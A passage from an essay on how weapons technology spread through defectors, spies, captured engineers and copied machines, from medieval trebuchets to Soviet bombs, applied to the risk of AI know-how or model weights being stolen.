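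Kublai already had nearly everything else he needed. He ruled northern China, where people had built traction trebuchets for well over a thousand years, so his carpenters and gunners understood the basic principle. His army had kept up the siege for four years before the engines arrived. The garrison might have given up soon anyway, and nobody can separate the effect of the stones from that of the blockade.

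A friendly ruler had lent the engineers, much as Justin II lent his masons to the Avars, so they were neither captives nor defectors. Marco Polo claimed that he, his father and his uncle had provided the engines, but by Yule's reckoning the three can't have reached Kublai's court before the end of 1274. Yule was reluctant to believe that Polo had made up the story. *Sino-Western Contacts* (1966) takes the engineers' Muslim names as proof that he invented it. It also says they came from Baghdad, whereas Yule traces them to other towns.

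In the same notes, Yule quotes a passage from the official history of the Song for 1273. The Song imitated the Muslim engines and, according to the passage, improved on them. They also protected buildings from the engines by joining twenty thick ropes of rice straw, laying them over the tops, and covering them with clay. The passage mentions no defector or captive. The Song seem to have learned just from being attacked with the engines, as McCotter suspects the Byzantines did when they first faced the Avars' trebuchets. Their emperor still submitted to the Mongols in 1276.

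### The founder who could not fire his gun

Orban, a Hungarian who cast bronze cannon, is the best-known defector of the period. The main account, which doesn't name him, is in *Decline and Fall of Byzantium to the Ottoman Turks* (English translation 1975), by the fifteenth-century Greek historian Doukas. Long before he defected, Orban came to Constantinople and offered his services to the emperor, who granted him a miserable stipend and then failed to pay even that. In 1452, desperate, he went to the Ottoman sultan, Mehmed II. Doukas thought Orban would have stayed in Constantinople for a quarter of what Mehmed gave him.

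Mehmed asked the founder whether he could cast a cannon big enough to break the city's walls. The founder said he could, and that he knew the walls precisely, but he couldn't promise to fire the cannon. Mehmed told him to cast it and leave the firing to others. The founder offered both a craft that took years to learn and information about the walls that he could have passed on in an afternoon.

Orban finished the gun in three months with bronze from Mehmed. At its trial in January 1453 it threw a stone a mile. Moving it to Constantinople took all of February and March. Sixty oxen pulled it on thirty linked wagons, two hundred men walked on each side to steady it, and another two hundred and fifty went ahead to build bridges over bad ground. The emperor could hardly afford one founder's wages, so he could not have paid for all this even if Orban had stayed.

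Doukas spent time in Ottoman territory that winter, so he was well placed to hear about the gun, but his account is inconsistent. He first says the founder could not fire a cannon, then later describes him finding the range with small stones before firing the large one. An envoy from Hungary laughs at the founder's aim and tells him to place three shots in a triangle, after which the wall comes down. Doukas admits that he is repeating hearsay about the envoy's motives, which involve a prophecy. He also says the Genoese merchants of Galata, across the harbour, supplied the oil with which the founder soaked the gun after each shot to stop it cracking. In his account, Christians provide the gun, the advice on aiming it and the means of maintaining it, while the Ottomans seem to contribute little besides money.

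Mehmed had about seventy guns at the siege of Constantinople, according to the University of Oxford's *Fall of Constantinople, 1453*, and Orban's was the largest. Doukas writes, without naming a traitor, that the Turks learned of the defenders' small firearms, which shot several lead balls at once, and soon had better ones.

### Two guns and a missing breech

Tanegashima, a small island south of Kyushu in Japan, is the closest case to an experiment. The monk Nanpo Bunshi wrote the main account in 1606, and Murai (2002) translates it in *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan*. In 1543 a large ship brought foreign traders to the island, two of whom had Portuguese names and carried matchlock guns. The island's young lord, Tokitaka, bought two of the guns at an exorbitant price. One of his retainers learned how to mix the powder, and Tokitaka practised until he never missed.

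He then told his blacksmiths to copy the guns. After months of work they got the shape right, but could not close one end of the barrel. Historians usually think the difficulty was the screw plug that sealed the breech, since Japanese smiths didn't use screws. The next year more foreign traders arrived, including a blacksmith who taught a local smith the method. Within a year or so the island had made several dozen guns.

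The same smiths failed with the artefact alone and succeeded once they had a teacher. They might have solved the problem themselves with another year's work, but no other case comes so close to showing what the specialist added. The visiting blacksmith probably had a few months at most to teach them, because ships came to Japan on the summer winds and usually left in October or November.

Bunshi was writing sixty-three years later for Tokitaka's son, and had good reason to make the island look important. But Tsumura (2024), in *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day*, has found good evidence that he worked from an older record. Bunshi gives the day of the ship's arrival in the traditional sixty-day cycle as well as by month and date, and the two match in only one year of that century, 1543. The smiths' failure would also be an odd thing to invent for a patron who wanted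 his family praised. Murai quotes an earlier Chinese work, from 1565, that says Portuguese traders taught the people of Tanegashima how to make guns. The three European accounts of early voyages that Tsumura compares don't mention firearms. Another Portuguese writer, Fernão Mendes Pinto, describes the guns' arrival as if he had seen it, which Murai finds hard to believe.

The weakest part of Bunshi's account is the story of how guns spread from the island. He had heard from an old man that a retainer carried one to eastern Japan, after his ship was blown off course around 1545, and that everyone there soon learned to use it. Murai doubts this. No other source mentions the retainer, and records show guns in use in the east only from the 1560s, much later than in the west. Some Japanese historians also think guns entered the country by other routes.

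### The cases side by side

| Case | What changed sides | Time until use | What the recipient already had | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire, 670s | Callinicus, a refugee | Unknown | Warships, oil, older incendiaries | Theophanes, about 140 years later |
| Bulgar siege engines, 812 | An unpaid engineer | 1 to 10 years | An army; little else on record | Theophanes, within a few years |
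| Siphons at Mesembria, 812 | 36 siphons and the liquid | No recorded use | No navy | Theophanes, within a few years |
| Xiangyang, 1273 | Two engineers on loan | Months after they arrived | A besieging army, local trebuchet builders | Chinese histories |
| Song copies, 1273 | Nobody; the Song faced the engines in war | Within about a year | Their own stone-throwers | Official Song history |
| Constantinople, 1453 | Orban | 3 months to cast, about 3 more to test and move | Bronze, oxen, labour, other guns | Doukas, a contemporary |
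| Tanegashima, 1543 | Two guns, then a blacksmith | Firing at once; copies in about 2 years | Skilled smiths | Bunshi, 63 years later |

An artefact was enough by itself when the recipient only wanted to use it and it was easy to use, as with Tokitaka's two guns. The Song also copied a machine from an artefact alone, but they were already expert builders of the same general type. The smiths of Tanegashima were just as skilled in their own trade. MLIT, Japan's ministry of land, infrastructure and transport, identifies Yaita Kinbei, the man Tokitaka told to copy the guns, as a sword maker. One step delayed the smiths because nothing in sword-making had prepared them for it.

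Tokitaka had two guns and needed a blacksmith only to make more. A thief with a model's weights would not need a specialist to make more copies, since anyone can copy a file.

Every specialist in the table relied on the recipient's resources. Orban is the clearest example, because he offered the same skill to two rulers and only one could pay for the bronze. Theophanes gives no such details about the engineer at Mesembria, though somebody must have supplied the timber and the men.

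### One expert or a steady supply

Each of these specialists may have made less difference than chroniclers suggest. The Arab engineer had presumably changed sides once before he joined the Bulgars, and Orban had left Hungary for Constantinople before he went to work for Mehmed. HistoryNet describes Orban as one of a growing band of technical mercenaries who worked across the Balkans. If so, Mehmed could probably have hired another founder, and the emperor would have gained little by locking Orban up.

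Epstein's work on European craftsmen describes a wider pattern. Over several centuries, the technical lead passed from northern Italy to southern Germany and Bohemia, then to the Low Countries, and finally to Britain. Each new leader added its predecessors' methods to its own. Epstein thought this was possible only because technicians could move and because rulers and cities in a divided continent competed to hire them. Guilds also helped by making it easier to absorb what immigrants knew. *S. R. Epstein (1960-2007) and the guilds*, a preface on his career, summarizes his conclusion that innovation before the Industrial Revolution was mostly an unintended result of this movement, which mixed knowledge from different regions. Most of these migrants were looking for work or had fled persecution, and had no particular wish to pass on secrets.

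Àgoston (2014), in *Firearms and Military Adaptation*, finds that the Ottomans kept adapting and improving the weapons they acquired and produced their own arms and munitions. Older scholarship had treated the many European founders who worked for them as proof that the empire depended on Western skill. Àgoston also gives much of the credit for Ottoman victories to good intelligence, supply and large professional armies. Producing arms locally doesn't prove that the Ottomans designed them, since their founders may still have been casting a foreigner's designs. But it does mean that the Ottomans had an arms industry that could absorb foreign specialists and carry on after they left. They already had artillery when Orban came to work for Mehmed, and he probably added a bigger gun for one siege.

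Tanegashima is the best example of a single expert making the difference, but even there the blacksmith came on a trading voyage. Murai thinks that both the first ship and the one that brought the blacksmith belonged to the Chinese smuggler Wang Zhi, who also shipped saltpetre and sulphur, two of the three ingredients of gunpowder. If the blacksmith had stayed at home, another might well have arrived by the same route a year or two later.

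### Failures that nobody wrote down

All these cases come from records that are more likely to include successes than failures. The surviving chronicles might look much the same whether six specialists changed sides and all succeeded, or six hundred did and only six succeeded.

More stories of fallen cities would not help, because they would still leave out the specialists who failed. Cipolla opens *The Diffusion of Innovations in Early Modern Europe* by noting that one well-known book on how innovations spread drew on 506 studies, and remarks that quantity isn't the same as quality. He was teasing a fashionable field, but the remark applies here too.

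The records also rarely mention people copying a machine by looking at it, because there was usually no dramatic event to report. The Song history is an exception. Epstein notes a similar imbalance in the European evidence. Craftsmen must have learned constantly from colleagues on the same site, but migrants left more traces because their moves led to disputes and petitions. Historians therefore know more about travelling experts than local ones, and may overrate the travellers' importance.

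Writers' desire to assign blame further distorts the picture. The Byzantine stories of Bousas, the Arab engineer and Orban have almost the same plot. In each, a useful man is loyal until his own side refuses to pay for him, and then a city falls. All three stories may be true, since unpaid experts do leave, but the plot also let a writer condemn an emperor or a garrison. Callinicus made a similar move in the other direction, to the Byzantines, and Theophanes called him a refugee.

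These cases offer little support for "rapid diffusion". In six of them, counting Bousas, one or two specialists brought a weapon to a new owner. Reasonable evidence from three, Xiangyang, Constantinople and Tanegashima, indicates that working weapons followed within about a year of the specialist's starting work. The timing is unknown for Callinicus and could be as long as ten years for the engineer at Mesembria, and the Bousas story may be fiction. Tanegashima is the only case in which anyone reports that the recipients had tried without help and failed. In all three quick cases, one well-supplied patron quickly gained a small number of weapons. The only dates in this group for a weapon's spread across a whole country are for guns in Japan, which took about twenty years to reach the east.

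## Weapons programmes with archives: spies, captured experts and copied machines

Between 1942 and 1947 the Soviet Union acquired foreign weapons know-how in three forms. Spies sent it documents about the American atomic bomb, its soldiers carried off German rocket engineers, and American crews in trouble landed some of their newest bombers on its territory. The same government wanted all three weapons and drew on the same war-damaged economy to build them, so these cases are easier to compare than those of a fort on the Danube and an island in Japan. Historians have also had access to many of the Soviet records since the 1990s, so they can roughly estimate what the transfers were worth.

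### What the atomic spies sent

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled the Nazis to England, worked on nuclear weapons there, and then joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He later confessed to spying for the Soviets since 1942, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. Ted Hall, the project's youngest physicist, was 19 when he offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Both men acted mainly from political conviction, as did most of the project's other spies.

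Guive Assadi's *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* looks for lessons about AI in historians' work, decrypted Soviet cables and notes from KGB files. According to a count Assadi cites, spies in the Manhattan Project sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material, covering bomb designs, methods of producing the nuclear material, and plans for one of the plants. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees spied for the Soviets, but an unusually large share of those who did held senior posts.

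The Americans also published an official account of the project themselves, the Smyth Report, on 11 August 1945, five days after they bombed Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, hoped it would make clear what former employees could and couldn't talk about. Assadi quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who thinks the report gave the Soviets a checklist of the problems they had to solve and a primer for thousands of newly drafted engineers. The report deliberately left things out, and the spies filled some of the gaps.

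Almost all of this was explicit knowledge, and the Soviets had good reason to distrust it. The FBI might have planted false designs, and the leaders of the Soviet programme had reason to expect execution if their first test failed. Two separate spies supplied the American bomb design, which made a trick less likely, but Soviet scientists still checked it repeatedly and adapted it. In the 1990s, some retired intelligence officers claimed that their information was responsible for the Soviet success, which angered the scientists so much that they published the secret record of their own work. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, they freely admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but it had also left many questions for them to answer themselves.

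### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American design, on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. By his estimate, then, the intelligence sped up their work by two to three years.

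Most other estimates are lower. In *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, says that Fuchs sped up the Soviet work by one to two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) cites Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, as saying that the spies could have saved one or two years at most. History Today reports a recent estimate of six months to two years.

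Dean was talking about Fuchs, while Holloway was considering everything the spies sent. Without Fuchs, Moscow would still have had the bomb design from its other source, so losing him would have set it back less than losing the whole network. The lower figures for Fuchs are therefore compatible with Holloway's. All of these figures are estimates, and Flerov belonged to a group of scientists who wanted credit for their own work.

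An American forecast provides a rough check on these estimates. In 1946, before anyone in the West knew how much the spies had sent, the CIA estimated that the Soviets might produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. If that was a fair guess for a programme without the stolen design, the spies brought the bomb forward by between a few months and about four years. That range includes nearly all of the estimates, so it is too wide to decide between them.

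Gordin doubts that the Soviets saved any time, because they spent so much effort checking the intelligence. He concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty". Assadi replies that checking a design should normally be easier than inventing one, which seems right. Holloway thought the intelligence would have been worth more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war.

He also thought that Soviet scientists could use the intelligence only because they were already so advanced. The country had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, competent engineers, and its own nuclear research from before the German invasion. Flerov likewise pointed out that the Soviets still had to make all the materials themselves. But the stolen information also eased their shortage of good uranium ore. Britain and the United States had bought up the world's best ore, and the design the spies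 supplied suited the poorer ore the Soviets had. Assadi concludes that the West's failure to keep its designs secret undermined its attempt to control uranium.

### German engineers in the East and the West

In the last years of the Second World War, German engineers at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, developed the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. Their leader, Wernher von Braun, and most of his senior colleagues chose to surrender to the Americans. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* reports that about 1,000 German engineers and family members moved into the American zone in June 1945, just ahead of the Red Army. The Soviets found the main V-2 factory largely abandoned and key documents missing.

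The Soviets hired the specialists they could find, including Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's flight control, and put them to work in Germany on a full set of drawings. In October 1946, soldiers arrived at the engineers' homes before dawn and told them to pack. Siddiqi's NASA history, *Challenge to Apollo*, counts 152 rocket specialists, or 495 people including their families. They were a small part of the deportation. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* describes a list of 2,200 specialists, more than half of them for the aircraft industry.

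The first V-2 launched from Soviet soil took off on 18 October 1947, a year after the Soviets deported the German specialists to the USSR and about two and a half years after Soviet engineers began studying the rocket in Germany. Eleven flew that autumn, and five reached their targets. The second rocket veered so far off course that the secret police general present feared it had hit a city. The minister in charge asked the Germans for help, and two of them, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, were instrumental in finding the fault. The Soviets already had rockets, drawings and capable engineers, but they still needed people who knew the V-2 well.

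The Soviet-built copy, the R-1, first appeared in 1948. Kokonos and Johnson (2019), in *The Forgotten Rocketeers*, write that its builders did not perfect it until 1950, when it was already out of date. Stalin's purges had wrecked Soviet rocket research in the late 1930s, and Sergei Korolev, who led the work on the copy, had spent about six years as a prisoner. At his new institute near Moscow, the roofs leaked, engineers used equipment crates as drawing tables, and 1,832 people quit in 1946 alone.

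The Soviets paid the Germans well but soon kept them away from important work. A German with a doctorate earned 6,000 roubles a month, the same as Korolev, whose deputy earned 2,500. Kokonos and Johnson take the good treatment as a sign of how much the Germans mattered, though it may also have been a way to get unwilling people to cooperate. About half of the Germans went straight to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake some 200 miles from Moscow, and others joined them later. RussianSpaceWeb describes the island branch as a way to employ the Germans while isolating them from the rest of the rocket programme. In December 1948 officials visited to review a new missile that Gröttrup's team had designed, and he told them that further work was pointless unless his people could do experiments. The review went well, but nobody built the missile. The Soviets began sending the Germans home in 1951, and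 Gröttrup left in 1953.

The Americans kept von Braun's core group of around 120 people together and gave its members increasing responsibility. Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex* describes the result as "replicating Peenemünde stateside". Von Braun later supervised the Saturn V Moon rocket, and his colleague Kurt Debus ran launches at Cape Canaveral. The Americans had also captured about 100 V-2s, while the Soviets had roughly a fifth as many, and began launching them more than a year before the Soviets did, so it is hard to say how much of the American head start came from the specialists.

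Historians still disagree about what the Germans contributed in the Soviet Union. Boris Chertok, who had recruited Gröttrup, wrote that the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 bore no German "birth marks". But according to Kokonos and Johnson, he also acknowledged that German help had saved the Soviets years of work. Both claims could be true if the Germans helped the Soviets catch up with the V-2 but had little to do with what came later. Kokonos and Johnson also say that Soviet planners judged a later design by Gröttrup's team better than Korolev's rival missile, the R-3. That is hard to reconcile with Siddiqi's account, in which a council of experts enthusiastically approved full development of the R-3 in December 1949.

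Other evidence from occupied Germany suggests that documents alone were often disappointing. The historian Douglas O'Reagan has studied Allied efforts to take German technology of every kind, from jet engines to toys. The Americans screened about 3 billion pages and sold reports based on them to industry, but the Allies repeatedly found that reports were not enough and they had to work alongside Germans for a long time. According to a summary of his book from the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine, the French placed students in German laboratories and factories, and learned more than the Americans and British did from their reports.

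O'Reagan quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, who said in 1948 that anyone with information to send should "wrap it up in a person". Yet Soviet scientists were then using documents from Los Alamos to build a bomb, and it worked the following year. They may have got more from documents because Stalin's bomb programme could assign thousands of people to the task, whereas an American toy maker who bought a report on a German process would probably not spend years making it work.

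### A bomber copied without its makers

The B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War, and its development cost the United States about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviets, who were not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft and eventually let the crews escape through Iran. The crews knew how to fly a B-29, but the Soviets had nobody who had designed or built one.

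Stalin ordered an exact copy in June 1945 and set a two-year deadline. Engineers took one aircraft apart, measured, weighed and photographed each piece, and kept a second aircraft for reference. Kaiserslautern American's *Soviet Bull* puts the part count at 105,000. About 1,000 draughtsmen made 40,000 drawings, and 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories took part. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, just under 23 months after the order. The Soviets built about 850 of them, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*.

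Engineers could not learn how to make every part of the bomber just by studying the aircraft. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, so engineers had to work out for each part whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would be strong enough. Walter Boyne, a former director of the US National Air and Space Museum, writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) that they still kept the bomber within one per cent of its intended weight. Plastics, electronics and the system for aiming the guns by remote control were harder to copy, and thousands of workers had to learn new skills. The engine was easier because Soviet factories had built engines under licence from Wright, the American firm that made the B-29's engines, and already had a suitable substitute.

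Soviet intelligence had also collected manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29 before the first one landed, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.*. By August 1944 Andrei Tupolev, the designer whom Stalin put in charge of the copy, had already drawn up a similar bomber of his own. Stalin decided to drop that project in June 1945, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It was behind schedule and lacked essential navigation and bombing equipment, but nobody knows when the bomber would have flown, or therefore how much time the copying saved.

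The smiths of Tanegashima had also copied an artefact without its makers, and a single unfamiliar step stopped them. Tupolev met hundreds of unfamiliar steps, but he could hand each one to a research institute or a factory, and the secret police put pressure on them to deliver. The Soviets had 152 German specialists to help with the V-2 and none of the B-29's makers, yet they copied the bomber at least as quickly, although it was a far bigger job. They had led the world in building large bombers in the 1930s, whereas their main rocket institute dated only from 1946, and Korolev's department there began with sixty engineers. Two cases can't prove much, and the bomber had a stricter deadline, but the comparison suggests that an experienced industry can help more than a large group of captured experts.

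### The same technology in Pakistan and Libya

A. Q. Khan's career allows the opposite comparison, between recipients of similar technology from the same source. The evidence is poorer because Pakistan has not opened its archives, and most of what outsiders know comes from investigators, inspectors and Khan's own statements.

Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who trained in Europe. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that supplied Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that made the parts. Assadi calls him the most significant nuclear spy outside the Manhattan Project and says he acted out of nationalism. Like most of the people who carried know-how in Carrigan's cases, he took it back to his own country.

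Khan was running his own enrichment laboratory by 1976. Pakistan had trained nuclear scientists and a determined government, but little precision industry, so he bought many parts from the European suppliers he knew. The laboratory could produce uranium suitable for a weapon by the first half of the 1980s, about seven or eight years after it started. Pakistan waited until 1998 to test a bomb, for political reasons as much as technical ones.

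Khan's network later sold the technology to other countries. From 1997 Libya bought some assembled centrifuges, ordered parts for about 10,000 more, and received drawings of a bomb. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted and searched, and in December Libya gave up the programme. International inspectors found that after six years Libya had set up only a few small groups of centrifuges and had not enriched any uranium.

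Libya's case doesn't clearly show that bought parts and drawings are useless without skill, though people often cite it as proof. Libya had oil money and few engineers, but it stopped after six years, a little less time than Pakistan needed with Khan in charge, and before most of its order arrived. Iran is a better test. It bought drawings and parts from the same network in 1987, had many more engineers than Libya, and lost centrifuges to the kind of mistake that Carrigan describes. It announced its first enriched uranium in 2006, so the drawings and parts were enough in the end, but it took about nineteen years, some of which Iran lost to war and politics.

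### Assadi's claim about scale

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. It sorts them into four problem areas, including international agreements and domestic safety rules. Espionage, the sole subject of Assadi's study, is not one of the four.

Assadi accepts Holloway's view that spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by two or three years, but thinks even this small gain mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South. He agreed to it in 1950, partly because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the Americans. He had other reasons to change his mind, including the communist victory in China in 1949, so a later bomb might not have delayed the war.

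The study's main claim about AI is that the value of stealing ideas about algorithms depends on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that current techniques will produce transformative AI if developers simply make their neural networks large enough. If that is true, Assadi argues, stolen ideas won't help a rival much, because the rival lacks hardware and the will to pay for it. If progress depends on a few key insights instead, a spy could easily pass one on. Assadi allows that spies might still help a rival a lot by explaining how the leader chooses its data, assembles its computing power, or makes the many small adjustments that a large system needs.

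Those exceptions may be more important than the rule. Scale mattered in the Manhattan Project too, since most of its effort went into producing nuclear material in enormous plants. The Soviets had to build their own plants, but their spies still seem to have saved them a year or more, partly because the stolen documents showed which methods had worked. Such information is more valuable in larger projects, where choosing the wrong method can waste a whole factory or, in AI, a very expensive training run.

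The cases also suggest that stolen technology is more useful to a thief with the industry to exploit it. A captured bomber was very useful to a country that could put 900 factories to work on it, while Libya got nothing from its centrifuges in six years. If scale matters most in AI, a stolen training recipe should likewise be most useful to a rival with nearly as many chips as the leader.

Assadi also leaves out the theft of a finished model, and considers only the theft of ideas, engineering data and tacit skill, which help a rival train its own models. In the 1940s spies had no practical way to steal what the big plants produced. Alan Nunn May, who spied on the Canadian part of the project, gave the Soviets 162 micrograms of enriched uranium, about the weight of three grains of table salt. But somebody who copies a file of model weights gets the entire product of a training run. So if scale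 matters most, stolen weights are worth more, even though stolen ideas may be worth less, as Assadi says.

Other differences make AI spying look easier than nuclear spying. Participants at a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies drive most AI research. Assadi expects money to tempt more people into spying at private companies, where the penalties are lower. Checking stolen information should also be easier. A company can often test a stolen technique on a small model within days, and its staff don't expect to be executed if the technique fails.

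Assadi is more doubtful about tacit knowledge. Spies could pass some of it on by moving to the rival or finding a way to write it down. But "research taste", a feel for which problems are worth pursuing, would be hard to transfer either way. The Soviet record supports some of this caution. George Koval and Oscar Seborer, Manhattan Project spies who escaped to the Soviet Union, were of limited use there because the authorities did not trust them. Suspicion of foreigners also helped keep Gröttrup and his colleagues on their island.

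Yet the Soviet bomb worked at the first attempt, although Fuchs was in England and Hall in America. Either the documents contained nearly everything that mattered, or Soviet scientists spent part of those four years working out the missing skills on their own. The archives are not much help in deciding which, because people rarely write down what they have learned to do by hand or by eye, so sociologists have had to ask the weapon designers.

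## Field studies of skill that cannot be written down

Weapon designers, like cyclists, can put only part of what they know into words. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge to explain this. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or the wrong idea, and still ride well.

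To explain why some skills cannot be written down, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) distinguishes what people attend to from what they rely on. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the feel of the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the ball. People also recognise faces by relying on details they couldn't list. Klaus Fuchs, for example, hesitated over photographs of Harry Gold, the courier who had carried his secrets, and recognised him only from a film of him walking about.

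Polanyi accepted that researchers can study a skilled person's movements and write some of them down, but he said a learner still has to discover how to coordinate them. He also argued that all knowledge is ultimately tacit, because even understanding a sentence takes a skill that nobody can fully describe. That claim makes the idea too broad to explain why some weapons spread faster than others. The historian of physics Peter Galison makes a related criticism in *Author's Response*. He wants scholars who call knowledge tacit to say whether anyone could have made it explicit, because people often keep quiet for commercial or military reasons.

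### Building a laser from the journals

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for a case in which he could tell whether a skill had passed from one group to another. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed physicists who were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory, which he calls Origin, first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days.

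In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve such transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period, for example as a student or visiting fellow.

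The teachers had all built a laser themselves. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

Contact with a successful builder was often not enough either, because the builders didn't know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and was led to believe that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

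This is good evidence that the published articles were inadequate, but weaker evidence that no article could have been adequate. Some researchers left things out on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that an article should prove you had built the laser without enabling anyone else to build it. Universities saw one another as competitors, and some scientists answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A later article was much more thorough, with scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements.

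Collins also admits that he chose a case in which tacit skill would be easy to see, because the field was new and the work experimental. He allows that a laboratory might have reinvented the laser without help. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind Origin in building a more advanced version.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins later decided that he had been mixing up three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) separates them by why people don't put them into words.

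*Relational* tacit knowledge is anything that people could describe if they made the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or it may not occur to them that the learner needs to hear it. Examples include knowing that a banister rail makes a good electrode and that people should wear gloves when assembling a centrifuge. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot explain how they do, such as balancing on a bicycle or pulling a trebuchet's rope at the right moment. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living among those who have it. A cyclist needs it to judge what the drivers in a city expect.

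In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins argues that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can yet foresee how to do this for collective knowledge. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, he says, but not the judgement of how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. Even when knowledge can be written down, a reader may not be able to use it, just as a beginner can't stay upright on a bicycle by reading a correct account of how cyclists balance.

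Collins says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge, which only secrecy protects. A careless telephone call can reveal it, and a company may already have it in an unpublished notebook or email. A learner can't easily tell the three kinds of knowledge apart, because each seems to require spending time with someone who has it. The historical cases are also hard to classify. Nobody can say whether the blacksmith who visited Tanegashima taught the local smiths a hand movement or an idea he could have drawn for them.

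### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University claimed that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly. They reported a quality factor, which is higher the slower the decay, of up to 400 million. Groups at several universities abroad tried to repeat the measurement, but until 1999 none got above about 50 million. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) describes how a group in Glasgow succeeded.

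The Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. Soon afterwards one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Chekhov left a crystal behind, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it, but measured only about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another, and in mid-June, after a week's work, they measured more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow group then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

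The group had mostly learned to be patient. They used to accept a reading if it came out the same all morning, whereas Chekhov would keep making tiny changes for days. He also halved the two and a half hours they spent pumping air out of the apparatus before each run, by settling for a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. All of this would fit in a paragraph, and Collins himself suggests that scientists could help others repeat their work by adding a little more to their reports.

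The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to persist through months of failure, because they had watched the Russians work and trusted their result. Someone working from stolen notes would lack that reason, and the Soviet scientists who received the spies' documents had the same problem.

Collins attributes only part of the delay to tacit knowledge. The Cold War had also kept Russian and Western physicists apart, and some in the West suspected that the crystals, rather than the technique, were special.

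### What weapon designers say they know

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied this approach to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists, and discussed only unclassified matters.

By the 1980s the designers had some of the fastest computers in the world, but they told their interviewers that even the best programs only approximated what would happen. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released was within 25 per cent of it. To decide when to trust a program, they relied on what they called judgement, built up over years of comparing predictions with tests. A new recruit with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had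 tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but couldn't. By one estimate, there were about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s.

If this is right, governments could partly uninvent nuclear weapons by ceasing to design and make them for about two generations. The documents would survive, but the people with the judgement would have died, and anyone who wanted new weapons would have to reinvent some of the craft. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the argument to a whole weapons complex, which a state would unmake by letting its skills erode and dismantling its materials and institutions.

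MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against taking the designers entirely at their word. Some were fighting a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in saying that computers could not replace tests. The designers had also spent their careers on advanced weapons with very little margin for error, while simpler weapons allow more error.

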